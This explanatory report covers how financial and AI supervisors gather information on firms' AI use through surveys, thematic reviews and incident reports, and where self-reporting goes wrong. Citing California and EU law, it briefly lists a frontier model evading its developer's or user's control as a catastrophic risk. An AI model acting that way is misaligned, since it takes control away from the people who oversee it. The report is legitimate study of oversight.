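# How supervisors learn what firms really do with AI

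## What supervisors need to find out, and why asking firms is not enough

Supervisors are public bodies with a continuing duty to check how firms behave. Bank regulators, the best-known example, license banks, collect figures from them, send staff into their offices and order changes when they find something wrong. This job now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), covering both the companies that build AI models and the far larger number of firms that use them. Supervisors need to know what goes on inside these firms, but AI is harder to see from outside than most of what they watch. A loan appears in a bank's accounts, but an employee's use of a chatbot on their phone does not, and a new model may have abilities that its builders have not discovered.

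Supervisors get most of what they know about how firms use AI from surveys, thematic reviews, on-site examinations, incident reports and whistleblowers. Much of this information comes from the firms themselves, which have reasons to slant what they report and sometimes lack the information supervisors need.

### Developers, deployers and their supervisors

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic build AI models, and deployers use those models in their own business, as a bank does when it runs its customer service on one. Most financial firms are deployers. In a worldwide survey for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 63% of firms had workflows that ran on outside companies' foundation models, the large general-purpose models that a firm can adapt to many tasks. A developer is also a deployer when its engineers write code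 with its newest model, often months before any customer can use it. This internal use matters a good deal for the risks below.

The legal terms are easy to confuse. European law uses "provider" for what most people would call a developer, and "deployer" for the firm that uses a system. In California's statute, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so the term covers the developer that releases a model but not the bank that uses it.

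Firms that deploy AI mostly answer to the supervisors they already had. Bank and insurance supervisors encounter AI in credit scoring and claims handling, labour inspectorates in hiring filters and shift-scheduling software, and safety regulators in machines and medical devices. For finance, the OECD's *Supervision of artificial intelligence in finance* (2026) concludes that member countries already have appropriate rules, but that supervisors may have trouble interpreting and applying them. The European Union also requires each member state to name a market surveillance authority that can request documents, evaluate AI systems already on the market and impose fines, though a separate authority may do this for financial institutions. Progress has been slow. According to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the Commission's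 list of national contact points had eight entries for 27 member states in March 2026.

Developers of the most advanced models answer to newer bodies. In the EU, only the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

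The American states have mostly designated offices to receive filings. Developers report to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in Illinois. In New York they report to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Two of the three recipients are therefore disaster agencies, and only New York's office belongs to a body with long experience of supervising firms. The states' attorneys general can sue developers, and New York's announced a dedicated AI unit to do so on 17 November 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), California's office collects and reviews reports but has no power to inspect a developer or test a model.

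What sets these newer bodies apart is their concern with frontier capability risk: the risk of severe harm from what the most advanced models can do, such as aiding cyberattacks or acting outside human control. California's legal version, "catastrophic risk", is narrow and numerical. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things:

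- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The EU's category of "systemic risk" is wider. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, and adds harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

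Ordinary supervisors cannot leave the risks from the most capable AI models to specialists, because such a model can harm a bank that has never bought it. In September 2026, New York's financial regulator told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful new AI model can be enough reason to update their risk assessments, as Law360 reported in *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*.

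### The four main laws

Four laws set most of the duties that frontier developers owe to supervisors. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models and AI systems, with stricter duties for riskier systems. Its duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation has deferred the duties for high-risk systems (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*). California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenues exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same thresholds as California's law but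 covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is modelled on California's law but adds a major requirement, independent audits of large developers. The audits and the duty to publish a safety framework start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

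Whether California's law covers a model depends on how much computing went into training it, and the developer is the one who knows. The California Legislature seems to have recognized this problem, since it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and aim for ones that people other than the developer can verify. Until that happens, supervisors have to rely partly on firms' own reports even to know which firms to supervise.

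### Four things a supervisor may want to know

Imagine a consumer lender whose policy allows staff to use only one approved AI tool. Several loan officers find it slow, so they paste applicants' bank statements into a public chatbot on their own phones, ask for a summary, and write their recommendations from it.

This lender's policy is the easiest thing for a supervisor to learn, because it is written down and the lender will gladly share it. The policy accurately records what management has decided, but it is almost useless as a guide to what the loan officers do. People often confuse the two. If a firm answers "we require human review of all AI outputs", the supervisor learns that the requirement exists but still does not know whether anyone reviews the outputs.

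The supervisor next needs to know which systems are in use. It wants a list of use cases, each an application of one or more models to a particular task. A well-run firm keeps such a list, called an AI inventory. The lender's inventory includes the approved tool but not the chatbot, which nobody bought, installed or registered.

Supervisors also need to know how those systems behave. The chatbot might tend to leave out irregular income when it summarises a bank statement, making self-employed applicants look poorer than they are. Even a complete inventory would not reveal that. Someone would have to compare a few hundred summaries with the original statements, and the summaries are on the loan officers' phones.

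Finally, supervisors need to find out about capability, meaning what the model could do for other users, with other instructions or with better tools. The model behind the chatbot might be able to find and exploit a security flaw in the lender's own payment system. The lender could use it to summarise bank statements for a year without a fault and not discover this, because nobody there has asked it to break into anything. On capability, the lender can only repeat what the developer told it. The developer can run tests and knows a good deal more, but while a successful break-in proves that the model can do it, a failed attempt may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

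For deployers, most of the supervisor's work is looking beyond the firm's policy to find out about its systems and behaviour. For frontier developers, capability matters most, and it is the hardest of the four to learn about by asking the firm.

### Five ways of finding out

The five sources differ in who starts the exchange, who selects the facts and whether anyone checks them.

In a supervisory survey, the supervisor sends many firms a standard questionnaire, which may be voluntary or compulsory. Each firm chooses which facts to include in its answers, and usually nobody checks them.

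In a thematic review, a supervisor studies one subject across a chosen group of firms. The supervisor starts the review and can press for more information, but relies mostly on answers, documents and meetings that the firms provide. It therefore checks a firm's account largely by comparing it with the firm's own documents and with what competitors report.

In an on-site examination, the supervisor's own staff visit one firm, choose which records, systems and people to examine, and carry out the checks, as far as their time and understanding allow.

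An incident report is a firm's notice to a supervisor that a defined kind of harm, failure or near miss has occurred. The firm decides whether an event fits the definition, and so whether a report is made, and it also writes the account. The supervisor checks that account only if it follows up afterwards.

A whistleblower is an insider who passes information to a supervisor or the public without the firm's approval. The insider makes first contact and chooses which facts to share, and the supervisor has to verify them. The AI Office has opened a secure online tool for these reports, in addition to a complaint form and a separate channel for companies that build on other firms' models.

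What a supervisor can learn from a firm's records depends on who selects them. Drawing twenty loan files at random tells the supervisor something about the lender's files as a whole, but letting the lender pick the twenty does not, because the lender will pick files it is happy to show.

### Why an honest-looking answer can be wrong

Self-reporting bias is the difference between what firms report and what is true. Firms can understate their use of AI, or overstate it, for example by counting every spreadsheet formula as AI. The bias has three causes, which can all be illustrated with one example. Suppose the lender's supervisor asks in a questionnaire, "Does your firm use generative AI in assessing credit applications?", and the lender's head of compliance writes "No".

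The head of compliance may not know. The inventory lists no such system, the managers report none, and the loan officers, who are breaking a rule, have kept quiet. Threatening to fine the lender for lying would not change the "No", because the people who filled in the form believed it was true. Evidence from outside management, such as network records or a conversation with a loan officer, would help.

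The head of compliance might instead know about the chatbot but understand the question differently. "Does your firm use" might mean systems that the firm has approved. "Assessing" might mean calculating the credit score, which an old statistical model still does, and not summarising the papers that a human then reads. On either reading "No" is a defensible answer, but another lender with the same habits could reasonably answer "Yes". The supervisor can fix this by asking a better question, with definitions and examples, and perhaps by telephoning the firm. The problem is worst when a supervisor adds up hundreds of answers, because the total then mixes differences in practice with differences in how firms read the question.

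The head of compliance may instead have found the chatbot last month and understood the question, but answered "No" because a "Yes" would bring an examination. Better definitions won't prevent this concealment, but penalties may, if the lender believes that an examiner or one of its loan officers could expose it.

From the supervisor's desk the three cases look the same.

Lawmakers have dealt with these causes unevenly. In passing SB 53, the California Legislature found that some developers' voluntary reporting was not "consistent and sufficient", and that the state needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Standard forms help when firms understand a question differently, and compulsion helps when they would prefer to stay silent, but neither gives a firm knowledge it lacks. The statute also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic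 risk, but it exempts any statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption is fair, because developers should not be penalized for an honest mistake about a model they only partly understand. But it also means a developer can comply with this rule and still file a summary that is wrong about what its model can do.

Firms can also choose not to find out what a supervisor would want to know. A lender that suspects its staff of using chatbots can decline to check the network records, and a developer that suspects its model of a dangerous ability can put off the test that would show whether it has one. Each can then tell the supervisor, without lying, that it does not know. Rules that punish only knowing falsehoods encourage this, because a firm that does not find out has nothing to disclose. California's exemption requires a statement to have been reasonable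 as well as sincere, so an attorney general could argue that it is unreasonable to vouch for a model one has chosen not to test. But the attorney general would first have to learn that the developer had avoided the test.

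## Surveys of AI use

A questionnaire is the cheapest way for a supervisor to examine a whole industry, and it is useful when the supervisor does not yet know which firms to worry about. Finland's financial supervisor sent one out in February 2025 to prepare for its new duties under the AI Act.

The best recent example comes from Britain. The Bank of England, which oversees the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms behave, have surveyed firms about AI four times since 2019. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), released on 26 October, reports the latest results. The survey was voluntary and open to all firms until 31 July, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire.

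### What British firms reported

Many of the detailed questions concerned AI agents, which are systems that use other software to carry out tasks. According to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms had deployed agents, and another 14% planned to within a year. Most of these agents helped people make decisions, but 46% of firms had agents that carried out actions within fixed rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which started and carried out actions with little human involvement at the time. Firms mostly kept agents away from sensitive work. No more than 9% used them, or expected to within a year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

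Firms also buy more of their AI than they used to. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that outside companies supplied 39% of the AI systems in the survey, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among systems firms rated highly material, meaning a failure would matter a good deal to the business or its customers, the outside share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024.

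### What firms say they know

The reliability of the firms' other answers depends partly on how well they understand the AI systems they use. Of the responding firms, 77% claimed deep knowledge of the systems they had built themselves, but only 24% claimed it for systems from outside suppliers.

Nobody tested these claims. "Deep knowledge" could mean that a bank's engineers can explain why a model rejected a particular applicant, or only that one of them has read the documentation. Firms also have a motive to claim deep knowledge, since admitting that they do not understand a system they built could prompt an examination. The 77% is therefore probably too high. The gap between the two figures is more trustworthy than either figure, because a general tendency for firms to overstate their knowledge would raise both.

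For outside systems, 81% of firms said they relied on vendor assurances and contracts. The consumer lender whose loan officers use a public chatbot might also buy a credit-scoring model. If the supervisor asked whether that model treats self-employed applicants fairly, the lender would probably copy its answer from the vendor's sales material. The supervisor would then receive the vendor's claims as if they were the lender's own answer.

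In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 46% of firms also said they had only a "partial understanding" of their AI technologies, and 34% claimed a "complete understanding". The report attributed this largely to third-party models. The 2024 question covered all of a firm's AI at once, so comparing its results with the 2026 figures can't establish a trend. But since then, outside suppliers have come to provide more than half of the systems that firms consider most material, and those are the systems that firms understand least.

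Monitoring has a similar gap. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the 2026 survey had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, tests for data leakage or periodic reviews of their systems. Almost every firm can therefore tell a supervisor what its policy is, but only around half have any measurements of how their systems behave.

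A supervisor that learns this can go to the vendor instead. Britain's Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, and the regulators were due to start overseeing them in July 2026. That would help with part of the problem, as the three largest suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. But this oversight concerns the resilience of the vendors' services, so the Bank may learn from it whether a data centre can survive a flood, but not how a model treats loan applicants.

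### Defining AI and choosing whom to ask

Before surveying firms, a supervisor has to decide what counts as AI. In 2024 the Bank of England defined it broadly as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, including computer systems that do tasks which "previously required human intelligence". Read literally, this covers a great deal of ordinary software, such as programs that add up ledgers, which people once had to do themselves.

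Finland's supervisor defined AI using a list of technologies that included rule-based systems, which are programs that follow instructions of the form "if X, do Y". *The use of artificial intelligence by financial sector actors* (Talvasto, Vaitomaa and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68% of respondents used such systems. Among firms that used AI against financial crime, 94% used rule-based systems somewhere in the business, though the survey could not show whether they used them for that purpose. A bank with a twenty-year-old filter that blocks large payments to new accounts could count as an AI user in this survey but not in one that excludes rule-based systems.

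Firms have trouble applying technical categories even when the supervisor defines them. Luxembourg's central bank (BCL) and its financial regulator surveyed firms through an online questionnaire in the summer of 2024 and published the results in the BCL's *Thematic review on the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Respondents had difficulty telling generative AI from natural language processing, the older field of software that handles text. They also rated 5% of their use cases as "high risk" under the AI Act, including some fraud-detection systems and models for calculating a bank's capital, which the Act excludes from that category. The authorities concluded that firms had relied on their own sense of a system's risk rather than the legal classification. A supervisor that used these answers to decide which firms to inspect would choose some of the wrong ones.

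The choice of recipients matters at least as much. Britain let firms volunteer, which probably favours those with an interest in AI and staff to spare. Finland's supervisor approached all banking groups, the branches of foreign banks and a couple of dozen consumer lenders, but only the insurers and payment companies it thought capable of developing and using AI. That is sensible if the aim is to learn about the firms most likely to need supervision, but the 83 responses cannot show how common AI is among Finnish insurers, because the supervisor left out those least likely to use it.

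Luxembourg's survey went to every firm of five types, 537 in all, and 461 answered. More than half of the respondents had 20 employees or fewer, and most were fund managers. Only 28% of respondents had AI in use or development, whereas 86% of firms in the British survey reported using it. Some of that gap reflects the two years between the surveys, but much of it must come from which firms were surveyed. In Luxembourg, 63% of payment and e-money companies had AI in use or development, compared with 38% of banks and only 15% of investment firms, so leaving out the investment firms would raise the country's overall rate.

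Commercial surveys reach another set of firms. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector's 'connective tissue'* reports that Finastra, which sells software to banks, found that 99% of British financial firms used AI in 2026. Finastra has an interest in the result, so its figure should not replace the regulators' 86%.

### How wording changes the answer

The clearest evidence that wording affects survey results comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys American businesses every two weeks. Until October 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no. In November 2025, the Bureau changed the phrase to "any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) describes how the measured share of firms using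 AI then rose from about 10% to 17%. Actual use did not grow that fast in a few weeks. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the figure stayed between 17% and 20% in the following months.

The new question may still undercount AI use. The European Union's statistical survey shows firms a list of eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition and machine learning, and asks whether they use any of them for any purpose. On average, five times as many European firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production. If American firms followed the same pattern, about 34% would have been using AI in early 2025, when 7% reported using it in response to the old question. That is twice the share that reported using it in response to the new question at the end of the year. The St. Louis Fed suggests that part of the remaining difference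 comes from the list. This is plausible, since a manager who would not describe the firm as an AI user may recognise its transcription software on the list. Firms also reported higher use in two longer Census questionnaires that listed more technologies and business functions.

Supervisors could borrow the list and test their questions on a few firms before sending them to hundreds. The Census Bureau does this through cognitive testing, in which researchers ask trial respondents how they understood each question. *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub*, a Bureau filing to the White House budget office, shows that the office required the Bureau to submit its final wording after these tests as a condition of approving the AI questions.

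### Who in the firm answers

People in the same economy give very different accounts of AI at work. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), an analysis for the Federal Reserve, compares three American surveys from late 2025.

| Survey | Who answers | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Businesses, most of them small | AI in any business function | 18% of firms |
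| Real-Time Population Survey | Individual workers | Generative AI in their own job | 41% of the workforce |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Seven kinds of AI technology | 78% of the workforce is at firms that use AI |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Text generation with large language models | 54% of the workforce is at firms that use them |

Most of the difference probably comes from whether a survey counts firms or workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but provide 56% of the jobs. If only those firms used AI, the adoption rate would be under 1% counted by firms and 56% counted by workers. Allen regards this, along with the surveys' wording, as the main explanation. An earlier Federal Reserve review, *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace* (Crane, Green and Soto, 2025), found adoption rates from 5% to about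 40% in surveys of firms.

The respondent's knowledge and motives may account for some of the rest. In the Census survey, 10% to 11% of respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI. A questionnaire that offered only "yes" and "no" would have made them guess. Allen also suspects that the pressure on respondents has reversed. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, firms worried about security and may have understated their use. Now that investors and boards expect efficiency, executives may overstate it. A supervisor could therefore see reported use rise for several years partly because firms have become more willing to report it.

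Financial supervisors face another version of this problem, because the firm that answers a survey may not run its own systems. In Luxembourg, 46% of respondents had handed their whole IT function to their corporate group, and 39% had no IT staff of their own. The Finnish branches of foreign banks usually leave AI development to the parent company, so a branch's description of how it monitors a model may be secondhand.

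### Firms that do not answer

Ninety-one of the 196 British firms did not complete the full survey, so nobody knows how they would have answered its questions about agents. Statisticians can still calculate how much those answers could have changed the results by using worst-case bounds, which assume nothing about the missing firms.

Let r be the share of firms that answered, p the share of those that said yes, and q the unknown share of the missing firms that would have said yes. The true share for all firms is

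rp + (1 − r)q.

Since q must lie between 0 and 1, the true share lies between rp and rp + (1 − r).

The formula works only if p is a share of the firms counted in r. The 2% with broadly autonomous agents is a share of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, which amounts to two firms. It would also be two firms if it were a share of only the 84 that had deployed agents. With r = 105/196 and p = 2%, the true share among all 196 firms is between about 1% and 47%.

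The true share is probably much nearer 1% than 47%. It would be 47% only if all 91 missing firms had broadly autonomous agents, and only two of the other 105 do. Even if the missing firms were ten times as likely to have them, the share for all 196 would be about 10%. Firms with agents also had more reason to finish a set of questions about agents than firms with nothing to report. Some of the firms best able to build such systems are holding back. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in the *Financial Times*. A firm might have stopped because it had an agent it would rather not discuss, but the upper bound of 47% covers that possibility.

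They don't account for wrong answers, which may be the bigger worry. If one in ten of the 103 firms that didn't report a broadly autonomous agent actually had one, the share among completed surveys would rise from 2% to about 11%. Such mistakes seem most likely with coding agents, since they are among the most widely deployed types and an engineer can often let one run without approving each step. A compliance department that wrote a rule requiring approval might not know that the engineers had turned the approval step off.

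The bounds also don't cover firms that never responded. If the survey had gone to 5,000 firms, for example, r would be about 2%, and the bounds would run from almost zero to 98%. The British regulators acknowledge this limit and present the results as evidence about the firms that took part, not as a comprehensive assessment.

Non-response leaves much less uncertainty in Luxembourg's survey, which 461 of 537 firms answered. It found a 28% adoption rate, and even under the worst assumptions about the firms that did not answer, the rate among all 537 would be between 24% and 38%. The gap between these bounds always equals the share of chosen firms that did not answer, which was 14% in Luxembourg and 46% for the British questions on agents. Getting more of the chosen firms to answer narrows the gap, but adding more volunteers to an open survey hardly helps.

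### Tools that the firm has not approved

The gap between surveys of workers and surveys of firms is probably a poor measure of hidden AI use. For a while, 35% to 40% of American workers reported using AI, while the Census survey found that only 5% to 7% of firms did. The St. Louis Fed attributes most of that difference to the Census survey's narrow question, and Allen doubts that unapproved use still explains much of it, because so many executives now say that their firms use AI.

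Allen cites early staff surveys, by the Conference Board in 2023 and by Microsoft and LinkedIn in 2024, which found that a meaningful amount of AI use took place without the knowledge or approval of management or the IT department. Once a firm has bought one AI tool, it answers "yes" when asked whether it has adopted AI, even if its staff also use five unapproved ones. The statistics then no longer reflect the unapproved tools that staff still use.

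In surveys, supervisors mostly ask whether firms permit AI tools, not how staff use them. In Luxembourg, 58% of firms let all employees use public tools such as ChatGPT, 6% let some employees use them, and 36% denied access. Banks were stricter, and 54% of them blocked the tools. A bank can block a website on its own computers but not on an employee's phone, so firms that reported a ban may know less about what their staff do. Of the firms that allowed access, 60% had no policy that covered it. These firms had avoided driving staff to use the tools in secret, but had given them no rules on which customer data they could paste in.

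A supervisor could estimate unapproved AI use at a firm more directly with an anonymous employee questionnaire than by inferring it from national surveys of different people. It could ask the firm for its list of approved tools, ask a random sample of staff which tools on a short list of common ones they use, and compare the two. Staff might still keep quiet if they suspected that their employer would see their answers, so the supervisor would have to collect the answers itself.

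### From answers to published figures

Supervisors usually publish totals without naming firms. This may make firms more candid with the public, but not necessarily with the regulator. The Bank of England thanked the surveyed firms' supervisors for their support throughout its 2024 survey, so a cautious compliance officer could reasonably expect those supervisors to see the answers.

Totals can also mislead when a few firms dominate them. Wraight reports that ten firms accounted for 43% of the AI systems in the 2026 British survey, while almost half of the respondents had ten or fewer systems. If one of those ten firms starts to count every version of a chatbot as a separate system, percentages for the whole sector will change. The share of systems rated highly material fell from 16% in 2024 to 7% in 2026 even though their number rose, because firms reported so many additional minor systems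 that the total must have more than doubled.

The figures for autonomy are also not directly comparable. In 2024, 2% of use cases made fully autonomous decisions, and in 2026, 2% of firms had broadly autonomous agents. The first figure is a share of use cases and the second a share of firms, and the two surveys described autonomy differently.

Even the main trend is uncertain. The proportion of British respondents using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, but the regulators caution that differences in respondents and scope limit the comparison. In 2024, 95% of insurers used AI, compared with 57% of financial infrastructure firms. If insurers replaced infrastructure firms as a fifth of the respondents, the total would rise by almost eight percentage points even if no firm changed its use of AI. Luxembourg's trend is more believable than Britain's because it compares only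 the types of firm that both of its surveys covered. On that basis, adoption rose from 30% to 43%.

Survey reports also contain simple errors. The Finnish report puts the share of respondents that use AI or plan to within two years at 73%. But its sector figures add up to 73 of 83 firms, or 88%, and it mentions ten firms with no such plans. The 73% seems to be a count printed as a percentage. The report also gives the number of foreign bank branches as 20 in one place and 29 in another. These errors are easy to find because the report includes the counts, which is a good reason for every supervisor to publish them.

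Britain published its survey results about three months after the survey closed, Finland after about four months and Luxembourg after about nine. The British survey runs only every two years, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026). That may be often enough to follow AI use in mortgages, but it is slow for following AI agents.

### Whether to make firms answer

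The survey of British firms was voluntary. A supervisor with the power to demand answers can bring the response rate, r, close to 1, which makes the worst-case bounds nearly equal. The supervisor can also order a named executive to sign the response, which gives that person a reason to check with colleagues before answering "No".

Compulsion does less for accuracy, since a head of compliance who doesn't know about the loan officers' chatbot still can't report it, and it could make firms less frank. Three-quarters of British respondents did not claim deep knowledge of the AI they had bought. If a damaging answer had carried the risk of a fine, lawyers would have drafted the replies, and many firms would have described their knowledge as "proportionate to the risk". Supervisors would do better to compel the facts they can check later, such as the list of systems, the name of each vendor and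 the date of the last test, and to keep questions about opinions voluntary.

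## Thematic reviews

A thematic review goes further than a survey because the supervisor can compare a firm's answers with its documents and ask about them in meetings. If the consumer lender wrote that it did not use generative AI in credit decisions, a reviewer could ask for its AI inventory, recent papers to the credit committee and contracts with software vendors, and check them against that answer.

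Some supervisors use the term differently. Luxembourg's authorities called a report based on an online questionnaire a "thematic review", so readers cannot tell from the name alone whether a supervisor read any of the firms' internal documents.

### How a review proceeds

A supervisor begins a thematic review by picking a few firms, usually ones where it expects to find a lot of AI, because reading documents takes much more staff time than adding up answers. It sends the firms a list of questions and asks for documents such as policies, registers of models and committee papers. Its staff compare each firm's answers with its documents, choose some systems to examine more closely and hold meetings about anything still unclear. Then they compare the firms with one another. The supervisor usually publishes the results as examples of good and poor practice, without naming firms, and can raise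 serious problems with a firm privately.

The best-documented example comes from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which polices how financial firms treat their customers. *Beware the gap* (2024) covers 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advisers, which ASIC chose because it judged them likely to use AI, based on their business models and its own intelligence. Each firm listed the AI use cases it was running or developing in December 2023 that affected consumers, directly or indirectly, for a total of 624. All 23 firms also sent supporting documents and answered questions about how they managed AI, and ASIC met 12 of them in June 2024.

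Firms with short lists gave details of every use case. For firms with long lists, ASIC chose which use cases to examine. This is much better than letting a firm choose what to show, but ASIC could not select a use case that was missing from the list.

Most firms told ASIC that most of their models had a "human in the loop", and on a questionnaire they could all have ticked the same box. By asking follow-up questions, ASIC learned that firms meant different things by the phrase. In some firms, a person made each decision with the model's output in front of them. In others, a person saw only the exceptions, helped to train the model, or tested it from time to time.

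Follow-up questions can also show that a firm had considered more than its first answer suggested. When firms listed the risks of each use case, very few mentioned algorithmic bias, meaning systematic errors that treat one group of people unfairly. When ASIC asked about bias directly, more firms showed that they had considered it, although one said it did not test for bias at all.

Some firms needed extra time to collect their use cases, and ASIC suspected that they had no single inventory. One firm required its staff to enter every model in a central register, but discovered that some were missing when it prepared the full list ASIC had requested. If ASIC had asked only whether the firm kept a register, it would have received a truthful but misleading "Yes".

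### Comparing firms

A supervisor that reads only one firm's papers has little idea what to expect of them. Two firms in the Australian review had problems with models that predicted whether borrowers would default. At the first firm, an outside vendor recalibrated the scores, and the firm noted that "time did not allow for thorough testing". It did not record the effects. The second firm noticed unexpected scores during its weekly monitoring, traced the cause, and checked for harm to customers, finding none. A supervisor that had never seen the second firm's monitoring might find the first firm's excuse reasonable.

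ASIC also sorted all 23 firms by how much they used AI on consumers and by how well developed their governance was, meaning their arrangements for making decisions about AI and overseeing its use.

| | Less mature governance | More mature governance |
|---|---|---|
| Significant AI use | 2 firms | 8 firms |
| Limited AI use | 9 firms | 4 firms |

The "gap" in the report's title is between AI use and governance. Governance already lagged behind AI use at only two firms, both relatively small and neither using generative AI. The eight heavy users with more mature governance ran 18 of the 22 generative AI use cases then in operation. ASIC was mostly worried about future gaps, because 14 firms planned to use more AI and only one of them seemed to have improved its governance first. The other 13 were improving theirs at the same time or still planning to.

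### The "black box" credit model

One of the firms whose governance had fallen behind used a model to score the risk that credit applicants would default. The score was one input into the firm's decisions, so a poor score could lead to a refusal or a smaller loan. The firm had no AI strategy, gave ASIC no policies on designing or overseeing AI, and had not rated the risk of any of its ten use cases.

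About ten months after the firm began using the model, one of its senior committees received an internal report on it. According to the report, the developers had "limited understanding" of the outside platform on which they built the model, critical parts of the documentation were missing, and nobody had set up a process to monitor the model. The model was a "black box with no ability to explain the variables in the scorecard". The report also described the model as stable, but acknowledged that the firm had limited means of checking this. The firm used the model for several more months, then replaced it with a simpler one that it could explain.

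If the supervisor had sent this firm a questionnaire instead, the firm could have answered without revealing that it had scored applicants for more than ten months with a model it could not explain. It could have chosen "partial understanding" when asked how well it understood its AI, as many British firms did. Once it had replaced the model, it could also have truthfully said that it used no model it could not explain.

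Internal papers are often franker because the writer wants something from colleagues. This report proposed revising the model, and a committee was unlikely to approve the work without hearing what was wrong. The writer also had no reason to word it for a regulator. The writer may have exaggerated the problems to win a budget, but the firm later paid to replace the model for the reason the report gave, which suggests that its managers believed the criticism.

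The report existed only because someone at the firm had examined the model and written down the result. A firm that had never examined its model would have had nothing so damaging to hand over, so it would have looked better. Supervisors should therefore treat the absence of internal criticism as a reason to ask more questions. Document requests also miss whatever nobody writes down, including the loan officers' use of their chatbot.

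### What the Australian figures leave out

ASIC is unusually open about the limits of its review, and readers can work out which way most of them bias the results.

ASIC looked for firms that were likely to use AI, so its figures overstate how much AI Australian financial firms use. Nine of the 13 light users in the sample had less mature governance, compared with two of the ten heavy users. If most firms outside the sample are also light users, governance is probably weaker across the sector than among the 23 firms reviewed.

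The count of 624, however, is too low for the firms that took part. The review left out back-office functions, investing and trading, and models used to comply with laws that other regulators enforce. Some larger firms also entered several use cases on one line, and ASIC counted each line as one use case unless the firm had confirmed the number. Three firms reported more than 100 use cases each, so they supplied at least 303 of the 624. Any percentage of use cases therefore describes those three firms about as much as the other 20, and their share might be even larger if the bundled use cases were counted separately.

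Models that firms had retired before the review do not appear, which makes growth look steeper than it was. ASIC's data include 17 use cases that firms deployed in 2019 and 136 from 2023. Some of the 2019 models had probably gone out of use by the time ASIC asked, while nearly everything from 2023 was still running. The omission also hides failures, because a firm that withdrew a faulty model in November 2023 could leave it off the list.

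Firms did not state the technique behind 13% of the use cases in operation, either because they considered it commercially sensitive or because a vendor had not told them. The same was true of only 2% of use cases in development. This affects one of the main findings, that firms were moving towards techniques that are hard to explain. Deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and generative AI together made up 18% of use cases in operation and 32% of those in development. If every unstated technique were one of these two, the figures would be 31% and 34%, and the shift would almost disappear. That assumption is extreme, but models that a vendor refuses to describe may well be more complex than average, so the true shift is probably smaller than it looks.

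The rise of generative AI is the only finding that holds even under the extreme assumption. Generative AI accounted for 5% of use cases in operation and 22% of those in development. Counting all the unstated models as generative AI would raise the first figure only to 18%.

The most serious limit is that ASIC did not test what any model did to consumers. It could establish that a firm did not understand its credit scores, but not whether the model had turned down anyone who should have received a loan. The scores may have been good, and some of the eight heavy users with more mature governance may have run models that treated customers badly. A review of this kind finds harm only where a firm has noticed and recorded it, so it will tend to miss some.

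### Boards that learn from vendors

A second Australian supervisor looked at larger firms two years later. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) oversees the financial soundness of banks, insurers and pension fund trustees. In late 2025 it examined AI at a selected group of the largest, and in April 2026 it described the common weaknesses in a letter to every firm it regulates (APRA, 2026).

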